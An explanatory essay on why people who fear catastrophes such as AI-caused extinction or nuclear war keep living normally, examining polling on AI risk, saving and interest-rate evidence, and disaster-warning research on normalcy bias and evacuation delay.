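# Why people carry on with ordinary life under large threats: normalcy bias, numbing, fatalism and diffusion of responsibility

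## The gap between what people say they fear and what they do

People who believe that a catastrophe is likely often go on living much as they did before. They have done so with nuclear war, climate breakdown and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Disaster researchers study what people do in the hours after a warning. Psychologists study how feeling and attention respond to very large or remote dangers, and how people in a group wait for one another to act. Some of the resulting terms are now in common use. *Normalcy bias* is the tendency to interpret a warning as part of ordinary life and underestimate the danger. *Psychic numbing*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term, is the shutting down of feeling in the face of mass death. *Diffusion of responsibility* is a person's weaker sense of duty to act when others could act too, and *fatalism* is the belief that one's own actions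 will not change the outcome.

Normalcy bias, numbing, fatalism and diffusion of responsibility are used to explain why people who believe in a threat so often take no *protective action*, meaning anything a person does to reduce harm from it, such as leaving, preparing, reporting or campaigning. To judge these explanations, we need to know how wide the gap between belief and action is, and whether people really hold the beliefs they report. AI is a useful case because pollsters have asked about it so often and in so many different ways.

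### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future". Twenty percent said very likely and 34 percent somewhat likely, or 53 percent in all after rounding. In September 2026, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults, for POLITICO, how great the risk was. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Philosophers call the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, *existential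 risk*.

Far fewer voters rank AI as a top issue than expect it to cause human extinction. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in eighteen among all other voters. The percentages are rounded and the groups are small, but on these numbers a voter who expects AI to end the species is hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue. The "don't care" in the title is still too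 strong, because a person who cares about AI may well rank it third, behind prices and healthcare.

People also seldom raise the subject unprompted. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* lists how voters described their feelings about AI, apparently in their own words. Ten percent spoke of fear or danger, down from 16 percent in 2023. Five percent mentioned jobs, and 1 percent expressed science-fiction fears.

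SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, an essay from October 2026, treats the turnout at one protest as the most exact measure of the gap between stated fear and action. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of several AI companies, in what the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest yet on AI safety. The essay cites that figure to support its verdict of "Nothing happened" on September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's public resignation set off a wave of alarm and several company heads endorsed a slower pace.

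That claim is too strong. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause frontier development. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But neither step needed many people, and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days before the resignation. The narrower claim that few members of the public changed what they do is more plausible, but the march is poor evidence for it. It took place in London, while the polls were American, and it came half a year before the alarm that was supposed to have moved people.

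People can also behave consistently with their poll answers without marching, because much of what they want is for somebody more powerful to act. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Someone who holds these views and votes accordingly every two years may be doing what the views require, but will not appear in a count of protesters.

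### What a poll answer measures

Some of the answers may not report beliefs at all. People tend to answer questions even if they have never considered them, and many lean towards agreeing with whatever the questioner says, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. It seems to have affected the Yahoo/YouGov results, in which majorities of 53 to 64 percent called each of the five predictions likely, whether hopeful or grim. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample must have called both likely. It seems doubtful that so many people had found a way to reconcile the two predictions, though a careful person perhaps could.

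The answer options may also have raised the figures. The five predictions had no "not sure" option. The previous question, on whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, did have one, and 13 percent chose it, while only 47 percent chose "mostly negative". So at least about 6 percent of respondents said AI would likely destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative.

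Far fewer people call extinction by AI likely when the question sets a deadline. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, which set no time limit, 44 percent called it very or somewhat likely. The two surveys used different answer scales, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference.

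Other questions include a condition or leave a word undefined. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans rate serious harm to humanity from advanced AI as very likely if its makers build it "without proper safeguards". A person can give that answer and still expect the safeguards. A "moderate" risk might mean one chance in three to one respondent and one in fifty to another. The choices offered also affect what people seem to want done. The POLITICO poll offered two options, and 48 percent preferred a pause in development while 31 percent preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30 percent chose to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Quinnipiac's result is closer to that of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), where Americans wanted development slower but not stopped.

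The results of two YouGov polls are hard to reconcile with people having settled beliefs about whether AI will end the human race. In the first, 46 percent were concerned that it would. In the later poll, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would. AI is a technology, so everyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology", and the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The polls had different samples and dates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

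Some answers may also express political allegiance. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose after March 2025, but the longer trend differs by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals may have paid more attention to the warnings, or professing concern may have become another way to disagree with President Trump, who dismissed the danger, but the polls don't show which explanation is right.

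Even a sincere, considered answer may mean something different from the headline based on it. A belief about probability is an estimate of how likely an event is. Worry is a feeling, and people have it more or less often. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how high people rank it unprompted. The word "concerned" doesn't distinguish between these. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. As Rethink Priorities pointed out about a similar question, such a respondent might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought makes them anxious.

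In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked adults separately how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Seventy-two percent worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Expecting AI to do more harm than good correlated more strongly with worry than believing it would cause extinction did. The researchers suggested that job loss is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people may feel they can do more about job loss. When respondents picked the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. Daily worry may well have grown since 2023.

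Confusing probability with worry can produce opposite headlines. Landymore's headline described the majority of Americans as "terrified", based on a question about the size of a risk. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most of the 402 participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Guingrich and Graziano collected those answers in June 2023, and one of their two groups had just spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot, so the study is weak evidence about public opinion in 2026. But even if both surveys had taken place at the same time, their results would not contradict each other, because a person can call the risk moderate and truthfully deny worrying about it.

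A Gallup survey of national worries in March 2026 cannot show how salient AI is, because it asked about sixteen set categories and AI was not one of them. The SmarterArticles essay nonetheless makes much of AI's absence from the results, which healthcare topped with 61 percent worried a great deal. The Argument's figure of 6 percent and the descriptions that Fox News gathered are better evidence.

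### Nuclear war in the 1980s

American polls showed the same spread of answers in the last decade of the Cold War. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined why people expressed a good deal of fear of nuclear war when asked about it directly, but far fewer named it as the most important problem facing the country. People answer an open question like the second with whatever comes to mind first, and they can dread something without thinking of it first.

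The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the surveys of the period in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The typical American in them thought a nuclear war was not very likely, expected to die if one came, seldom thought or worried about it, and did nothing to prevent it. Believing that war was unlikely gave people less reason to act, but it does not fully explain why they did nothing about an event they expected to kill them if it happened, and gave it so little thought.

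Some people did act. In June 1982, hundreds of thousands marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. They were a small fraction of the population, and Fiske's typical American was not among them, but their number makes it hard to argue that people are psychologically unable to respond to a danger on this scale, or that 300 people in King's Cross is some natural limit.

### From threat to action

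Several steps lie between hearing of a threat and acting on it, and people can stop at any of them. They have to find the warning believable. They usually look for more information and check with others before they act, which disaster researchers call *milling*, and normalcy bias would take effect at this stage. People also judge from experience, and after years in which nothing bad has happened they can come to care less about a hazard, which is called *complacency*.

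People who accept that a danger is real may still feel very little about it. Others may feel afraid but attend to other things because the threat has *psychological distance*, meaning that it seems far off in time or place, unlikely, or a problem for other kinds of people. To act, people must also see the threat as their own responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility makes this harder, as does *pluralistic ignorance*, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think because each mistakes the others' calm for lack of concern. Finally, people need *efficacy*, the belief that an action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Without this belief, they are fatalistic.

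People do not go through these steps in order. Some act out of duty without feeling much, and others campaign for years with little hope of success. The order is useful because researchers have studied each step in separate experiments, and because poll answers don't show which step failed. A voter who calls extinction likely but leaves AI out of their top two issues may not believe their own answer, may believe it and feel nothing, or may be frightened but see no point in ranking AI higher.

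It is also possible that people who carry on with ordinary life are making no mistake. "Bias" means a consistent departure from a correct response, so anyone who uses the word assumes that the correct response is known. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and still goes to work on Monday. Anyone who calls this normalcy bias is claiming to know what that person should be doing instead.

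## How much a large risk should change a person's life

A risk of extinction can give people two reasons to change how they live. They may not live to enjoy what they are saving or training for, and they may be able to help lower the risk. These reasons call for very different amounts of change, and a person who judges one correctly can still badly misjudge the other.

### Private plans

Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10 percent and thinks the danger is the same every year. The yearly risk, or *hazard rate*, is then about 1.05 percent (the *h* for which e^(−10*h*) = 0.9). If the hazard persists, the chance that humanity survives thirty years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. If the person instead puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 50 percent, the hazard rate is 6.9 percent a year and the chance of surviving thirty years is 12.5 percent.

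Older people already live with hazards like these. Americans in their early sixties have roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in a given year, and they still book holidays and manage their pensions. A hazard of 6.9 percent is closer to that of people in their early eighties, who plan quite differently.

A textbook model gives a rough idea of how much extinction risk should reduce saving. A person divides a sum of money between spending now and spending in thirty years, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction (economists call this logarithmic utility). If they are not impatient and face no risk, they save half. Extinction risk reduces the weight they give to later spending, because they may not be alive to do it.

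| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly hazard | Chance humanity lasts thirty years | Share of the money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 97% | 49% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 73% | 42% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 12.5% | 11% |

So at a 10 percent risk, a person should save somewhat less, but anyone who stops saving has a 73 percent chance of needing the money. At 50 percent, a person who still puts away half their money for the 2050s either doesn't hold the belief or isn't acting on it. Other long commitments follow the same pattern. The chance that a child born today would reach eighteen without an extinction is 83 percent at the lower risk and 29 percent at the higher one.

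The constant hazard is quite a strong assumption. If the danger instead comes with the arrival of very powerful AI and is over, one way or the other, within ten years, a person who puts the risk at 10 percent has a 90 percent chance of surviving thirty years instead of 73 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the chance is 50 percent instead of 12.5. The time frame also matters. A 50 percent chance of extinction within a century works out to only 0.7 percent a year, so someone who expects this has less reason to change their private plans than someone who expects a 10 percent chance within a decade. Many of the voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely may expect it only after they have retired.

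Extinction also differs from an early death because it leaves no heirs. A parent who expects to die young may save more for the children, but that reason disappears if the children are expected to die too. A catastrophe with survivors could justify saving more, since money and supplies would help people get through it.

### What lowering the risk is worth

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The *value of a statistical life* is the total a large group would pay for small safety improvements that prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars. At that rate, cutting a person's risk of death by one in 100,000 is worth $142 to them, and cutting it by one percentage point is worth $142,000.

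At $142,000 per person, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about $48 trillion to some 340 million Americans, or around a year and a half of the country's output. This figure is rough, because economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, and many households could not pay $142,000 for anything. It also leaves out the benefit to people abroad and people not yet born, which would make it higher. Even if the figure is ten times too high, the United States should spend a trillion dollars if that would buy the reduction.

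The calculation is very different for one person. Suppose a million people campaign, contribute equally, and together cut the risk by one percentage point. Each campaigner then lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, which is worth 14 cents to that person in improved odds of survival and $48 million to all Americans. A purely selfish person would not campaign, however well they understood the danger. This problem is harder than the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's action is enough, and it makes fatalism about one's own influence nearly accurate.

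Few people are purely selfish, though. Someone who gives each stranger's life a ten-thousandth of the weight of their own would still value their part in the campaign at about $4,800. If the campaign had only a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, that would fall to $48, which might be less than an afternoon of their time is worth. So the case for joining depends mainly on how likely the campaign is to succeed, and a person can believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and reasonably doubt that a particular march or petition will have any effect.

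*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a modelling paper on AI and economic growth, concludes that society is "significantly underinvesting" in reducing existential risk, even under fairly conservative assumptions. This conclusion concerns what societies should spend, and it can hold when each person has little private reason to contribute.

This changes which kinds of inaction look like mistakes. Going to work on Monday is not evidence of bias in someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. But people who expect extinction rank AI as a leading issue about as often as other voters do, which is harder to explain because naming an issue to a pollster requires no sacrifice. They may doubt that politicians can do much about it.

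### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People adjust their plans when they learn that their own lives will be longer or shorter. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) collects several examples. When an AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and lengthened lives there, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people invested more in farming and livestock. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around sixty, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

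It is harder to establish whether a shared threat has the same effect, because everyone faces it at once. During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that people who fear nuclear war expect a shorter future and are less willing to put off spending. His 1982 paper, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared the rate of private saving in the United States with the perceived threat of war. He measured that threat partly by the Doomsday Clock, which shows how near the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. He found a large and statistically significant effect, but did not regard it as conclusive. His 1986 paper, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added several alternative measures of the threat to a standard equation for predicting saving.

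His caution is justified. The *Bulletin* moved the clock only about ten times between 1947 and 1982, and a small group of experts chose the settings, so the clock is at best an indirect measure of public fear. Inflation, taxes and pensions also changed over those years. With so few clock movements, it is easy to find a series that matches them by chance.

The later paper *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) compared individuals instead of years, using telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990 with a sample of 431 people. Those who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The relationship held after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. (The 2023 draft by Chow and his co-authors gives this result with the sign reversed.)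 Slemrod also compared nineteen rich countries in the 1980s and found that those with more fear of nuclear war tended to save less, though the pattern was only suggestive.

This is better evidence than the clock, but it still can't show that fear caused people to save less. People who feel that life is out of control may both expect war and spend what they earn, and the survey's psychological questions may not have captured that feeling. The American personal saving rate also fell after 1990, when fear of nuclear war was fading and, on this theory, saving should have risen. The stock market boom is one possible reason.

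If the studies are right that fear of war reduced saving, it did so by much less than people's stated beliefs would justify. At the end of 1983, according to Gallup polls that Russett and Slemrod cite, 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. If they had expected to die in it, half the country should have nearly given up saving for retirement, and nothing like that happened. Some of them may have expected to survive the war, and some may not have meant the number they gave.

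### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at markets instead of polls. If many people expected to die soon, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Rapid economic growth would have the same effect, since people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. So real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise whether investors expect *transformative AI* (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) to make them rich or to kill them.

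The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule, *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*. Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. The risk of extinction is part of *ρ*. In Chow and colleagues' example, *ρ* and *g* are both 1 percent and *σ* is 1, so the real rate is 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent. Keeping growth at 1 percent and adding the hazards from the table to *ρ* gives a rate of about 3 percent for a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, and about 9 percent for a 50 percent chance.

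Actual rates are high by recent standards but far below 9 percent. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 percent and said that markets did not seem to share San Francisco's expectations with much confidence. In August, the US government sold inflation-protected bonds with about thirty years left at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

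The Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 3 percent if investors expect 1 percent growth and a 10 percent risk of extinction each decade, and also if they expect 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction. Halperin similarly said that an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, and that rates are evidence against the extreme scenario arriving soon. Interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors don't act as if extinction within ten years were as likely as not, but they give very little evidence of whether investors believe in a 10 percent risk, which is the more interesting case.

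The timing of the recent rise in real interest rates does not fit growing fear of AI. Many estimates of the *natural rate*, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in the three days around each major AI release and found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those periods. AI could still be raising rates through borrowing, since a company that borrows to build a data centre pushes up interest rates whether or not anyone expects a catastrophe. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade with heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments.

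In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined thirty releases by four leading AI developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. So investors seem to respond to AI progress, but the direction is puzzling, because growing fear of extinction or growing hope of a boom should raise yields.

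One reading is that each release made investors think an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely. In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release would have to lower the yearly probability of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If those falls were permanent, they would add up to almost three points over thirty releases, so investors would have needed to start with a yearly probability of about 3 percent in 2022. That seems high for bond traders at a time when most people had never used a chatbot. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI gains go to wealthy people who save much of what they receive. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces another explanation, that good news about AI makes US government debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a complication by reporting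 that yields fell after releases of models whose developers kept the weights private, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that low rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. A third possibility is that the link between belief and saving is weaker than the theory assumes. In their data from up to 89 countries, real rates rise with expected growth, but expected growth accounts for between 1 and 27 percent of the variation. They have no comparable data for extinction. An investor who correctly predicts extinction also can't collect winnings after it happens, and gains only by spending sooner or by selling once others have become frightened. Some believers may even have reason to save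 more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which the households that are richest when AI arrives control more of the automated labour, so everyone who sees it coming wants to build up wealth first.

Some people have changed their lives a great deal because of what they expect from AI. Halperin pointed out that people in San Francisco are redirecting their careers and tens of billions of dollars because they believe another industrial revolution is close. But most of that money and effort goes into building the technology, so it is better evidence of excitement than of fear.

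### The case for carrying on

In his 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*, the writer C. S. Lewis told people to live with the atomic bomb as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year, or when Vikings might land any night. He argued that everyone was already going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and that the bomb added one more way. If the bomb came, he hoped people would be working, teaching, bathing their children or playing tennis rather than huddled together thinking about bombs.

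Lewis's advice holds up well for private life, and at a risk of 10 percent it is close to the response one would calculate. His reasoning is weaker. The date of a person's death matters even though everyone dies eventually, since a pension makes sense for someone who will die at ninety but not for someone who will die next year. Lewis also argued that all life will end when the universe runs down, whether or not the bomb is used. Halperin's interviewer raised the same prospect, and Halperin replied that it would affect interest rates only over that immensely long horizon.

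The comparison with plague is also incomplete, because London refilled after each epidemic, but nobody would be left to rebuild after an extinction. And Lewis was writing mainly about how to face the danger, not how to reduce it. People can carry on with ordinary life and still help to reduce the danger. A parent who spends half an hour bathing the children, for example, can write to a senator once they are in bed.

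Other people carry on because they think the risk is small. The most developed version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades, because companies had to turn inventions into products and people had to reorganise their work around them. They see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They also think drastic measures to prevent an AI takeover would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

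Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. They want institutions that can adapt quickly to harms nobody foresaw. Their central claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. Their critics would dispute that claim, because a sufficiently capable system could do damage while its developer was still testing it.

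A person who accepts the normal-technology view and lives as before is acting on a forecast, not showing normalcy bias. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are an unusual group, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views. Still, the optimists' view doesn't seem to come from failing to grasp how bad extinction would be.

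The normal-technology view offers less support for dismissing a 10 percent risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. A median forecast of slow, manageable change is compatible with a 10 percent chance of something much worse, and the benchmark depends on that chance. Anyone who uses their essay as a reason to do nothing also has to believe there is only a small chance, perhaps 1 percent or less, that Narayanan and Kapoor are badly wrong.

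The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a different group, people who accept the arguments for a substantial risk but don't believe them at a gut level. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that many of them will become far more worried once they see very advanced AI up close. If they can predict this, they should be more worried already. A rational person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who sees an even chance that they will put the risk at 20 percent in five years must therefore put it at 10 percent or more now, even if it feels lower.

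By the same rule, a person should also allow for futures in which AI turns out to be easier to control than they feared and their estimate of the risk falls. A gut feeling that the risk is lower than their considered estimate may also be right, because long chains of plausible argument often fail. In that case, they should lower the considered estimate too, so that they use the same number in conversation and in making plans.

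Carlsmith's argument also concerns probabilities more than feelings. People who expect to be more frightened later aren't making a mistake if their estimate of the risk would stay the same. But suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent today and does nothing, yet expects to drop everything and campaign on the day a machine outperforms every human expert. They need to explain what they would learn on that day. If they already expect it to come, they may learn very little.

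## Why people doubt and check a warning before they act

Warnings of floods and fires are easier to study than warnings about nuclear war or AI because the danger arrives within hours, and researchers can ask who left, when, and what they did first. Some of the earliest evidence for what came to be called normalcy bias comes from a flood in Denver in 1965. At about 5:30 in the afternoon, police drove through the suburbs announcing that a 20-foot wall of water was coming and that residents had 5 to 15 minutes to reach high ground. A woman walked over to one of the police cars and asked which theatre it was playing at, and the officer needed several exchanges to convince her that the warning was not a publicity stunt.

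The sociologists Thomas Drabek and John Stephenson studied a random sample of 278 families from about 3,700 that had evacuated. Thompson (1986) gives their figures for how people responded to different warnings in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster*.

| What the warning said | Carried on as before | Tried to confirm it | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some areas are flooding or evacuating | 36% | 38% | 26% |
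| The river is rising | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Flood water is coming down the Platte | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Evacuate | 22% | 18% | 60% |

Even among people who heard a plain instruction to evacuate, 40 percent did something else. The wording may have mattered less than the table suggests, because the source mattered too. Sixty percent were sceptical when the advice came from the media or from friends and relatives, but only 22 percent when it came from the authorities. The police also started with the families closest to the river, who had the most reason to go. The sample excluded families who refused to evacuate.

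People had some reason to doubt the warning. The river had not had a major flood for a century, and the police announced that people had at most 15 minutes, but the water arrived nearly three hours later, at 8:15. Up to a third of the families who left immediately returned home, often by slipping through police lines. The evacuation still worked, and according to Thompson, nobody died.

Drabek summarized the general result in *Human System Responses to Disaster*, his 1986 inventory of research findings: "The initial response to a disaster warning is disbelief." In *Human Response to Disasters* (1985), Mikami and Ikeda drew partly on surveys in four Japanese communities and confirmed that people interpret signs of danger as part of daily life and underestimate the possibility of a disaster, which is close to the usual definition of normalcy bias. In 1994, the Israeli psychologists Haim Omer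 and Nahman Alon used "normalcy bias" to mean underestimating how likely or how disruptive a disaster will be. They paired it with an "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well victims will cope.

The term "normalcy bias" is used for slightly different mistakes, such as misreading a siren in the minutes after it sounds and expecting too little disruption when planning years ahead. Popular writers have since stretched it to cover passengers who sit motionless in a burning aircraft. Because these behaviours share a name, people can easily assume that they all have the same cause.

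### From hearing a warning to acting on it

The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews several decades of research on what people do between receiving a warning and taking protective action. Before they act, people have to hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. During this process they also check what they have heard, which is called milling.

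A warning can fail because people don't hear it, don't believe it or don't think it applies to them. On 11 September 2001, people in the North Tower of the World Trade Center did not hear repeated orders to evacuate because the crash had damaged the equipment. *When Disaster Strikes* (Robinson and Higgins, 2012) quotes a passenger aboard the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012 who heard that the ship was sinking but did not believe it because the news came from "a dancer and they do drama". In Denver, people who accepted that a flood was coming still thought it would miss their own house.

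Milling happens whatever the hazard, whoever sends the warning and however it arrives. But people also delay for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as packing and waiting for their families. In Denver, 92 percent of the families who were together when the warning came left together. In 41 percent of the sample, family members were apart, and their first concern was to reach one another. According to the National Academies, households with children or pets wait until everyone is with them.

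Mawson (2005) argues that people in physical danger typically seek out familiar people and places rather than fight or flee, even if that means staying in danger or moving towards it. A father who drives into a flood zone to collect his daughter from school may fully understand the danger, but an observer who sees only that he has not left could easily attribute his behaviour to normalcy bias.

### The World Trade Center

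One of the most detailed studies of an evacuation is *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), which examined the evacuation of the two World Trade Center towers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It draws on 803 telephone interviews with survivors, more than 225 face-to-face interviews and transcripts of emergency calls, among other sources.

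The first plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 a.m. Sixty-three percent of the survivors there felt the building move, and 41 percent immediately thought their lives were at risk. Half of the survivors from floors up to the 76th started to leave within three minutes. Half of those from floors 77 to 91, just below the impact, had left their floor within five minutes. The average delay was about six minutes because a few people took much longer, some of them more than half an hour.

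Most of them spent this time milling and getting ready. Seventy percent talked to others, 46 percent gathered their belongings, 30 percent helped somebody and 23 percent searched for people. Twenty-eight percent looked for information, and 43 percent of those could not find what they wanted. Six percent shut down their computers. One survivor from a floor in the 60s went back to the fax machine to resend documents that had failed to go through. Only 3 percent of survivors said they had carried on working, although people often tell stories like this one to illustrate normalcy bias.

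Averill and colleagues also built a statistical model of what lengthened the delay. People who noticed more signs of damage were more likely to seek information, and those who sought information did more before leaving, which took time. The model explains 49 percent of the variation in delay in the North Tower and 56 percent in the South Tower. Feeling in danger did not directly affect delay, but in the South Tower it slowed people down by leading them to seek more information and do more to prepare. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, also found longer delays among survivors who saw the event as more serious.

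Normalcy bias doesn't easily explain this. If people had stayed mainly because they underestimated the danger, those who felt most at risk should have left first. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, because someone who lingers has more time to smell jet fuel, ask questions and become frightened. Averill and colleagues accept this in their second model, of how fast people went down the stairs, where they treat delay as a cause of noticing damage instead of a result. Some people near the damage also had practical reasons for delay, such as injured colleagues or debris blocking the door.

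In the North Tower, survivors from the highest floors took longest to leave, yet in both analyses being higher up made people quicker once the other factors were held constant. This is probably because people higher up were in more of a hurry but also saw more damage and did more before leaving, which added more time than hurrying saved.

### The claim that most people freeze

Popular articles often say that 70 or 80 percent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. People online credit the 80 percent figure to Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, but that article says "about 70%". It adds that 10 to 15 percent of people act appropriately and another 10 to 15 percent "freak out". It lists several publications at the end but doesn't indicate which one the numbers came from.

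The most likely source of the split is John Leach, a psychologist and military survival instructor whose estimates are almost the same. The figures attributed to him vary. Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) credits him with a "10/80/10 rule", in which 80 percent of people are stunned, 10 percent act rationally and 10 percent become hysterical. Michael Bond's BBC article *How to survive a disaster* says 75 percent are too bewildered to think clearly. Robinson and Higgins cite Leach's 1994 book for a range of 65 to 80 percent.

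These numbers may come partly from earlier work. In *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, Tyhurst (1951) divided reactions to disaster into phases of impact, recoil and aftermath, much as Leach later did, and estimated that most victims were stunned and bewildered.

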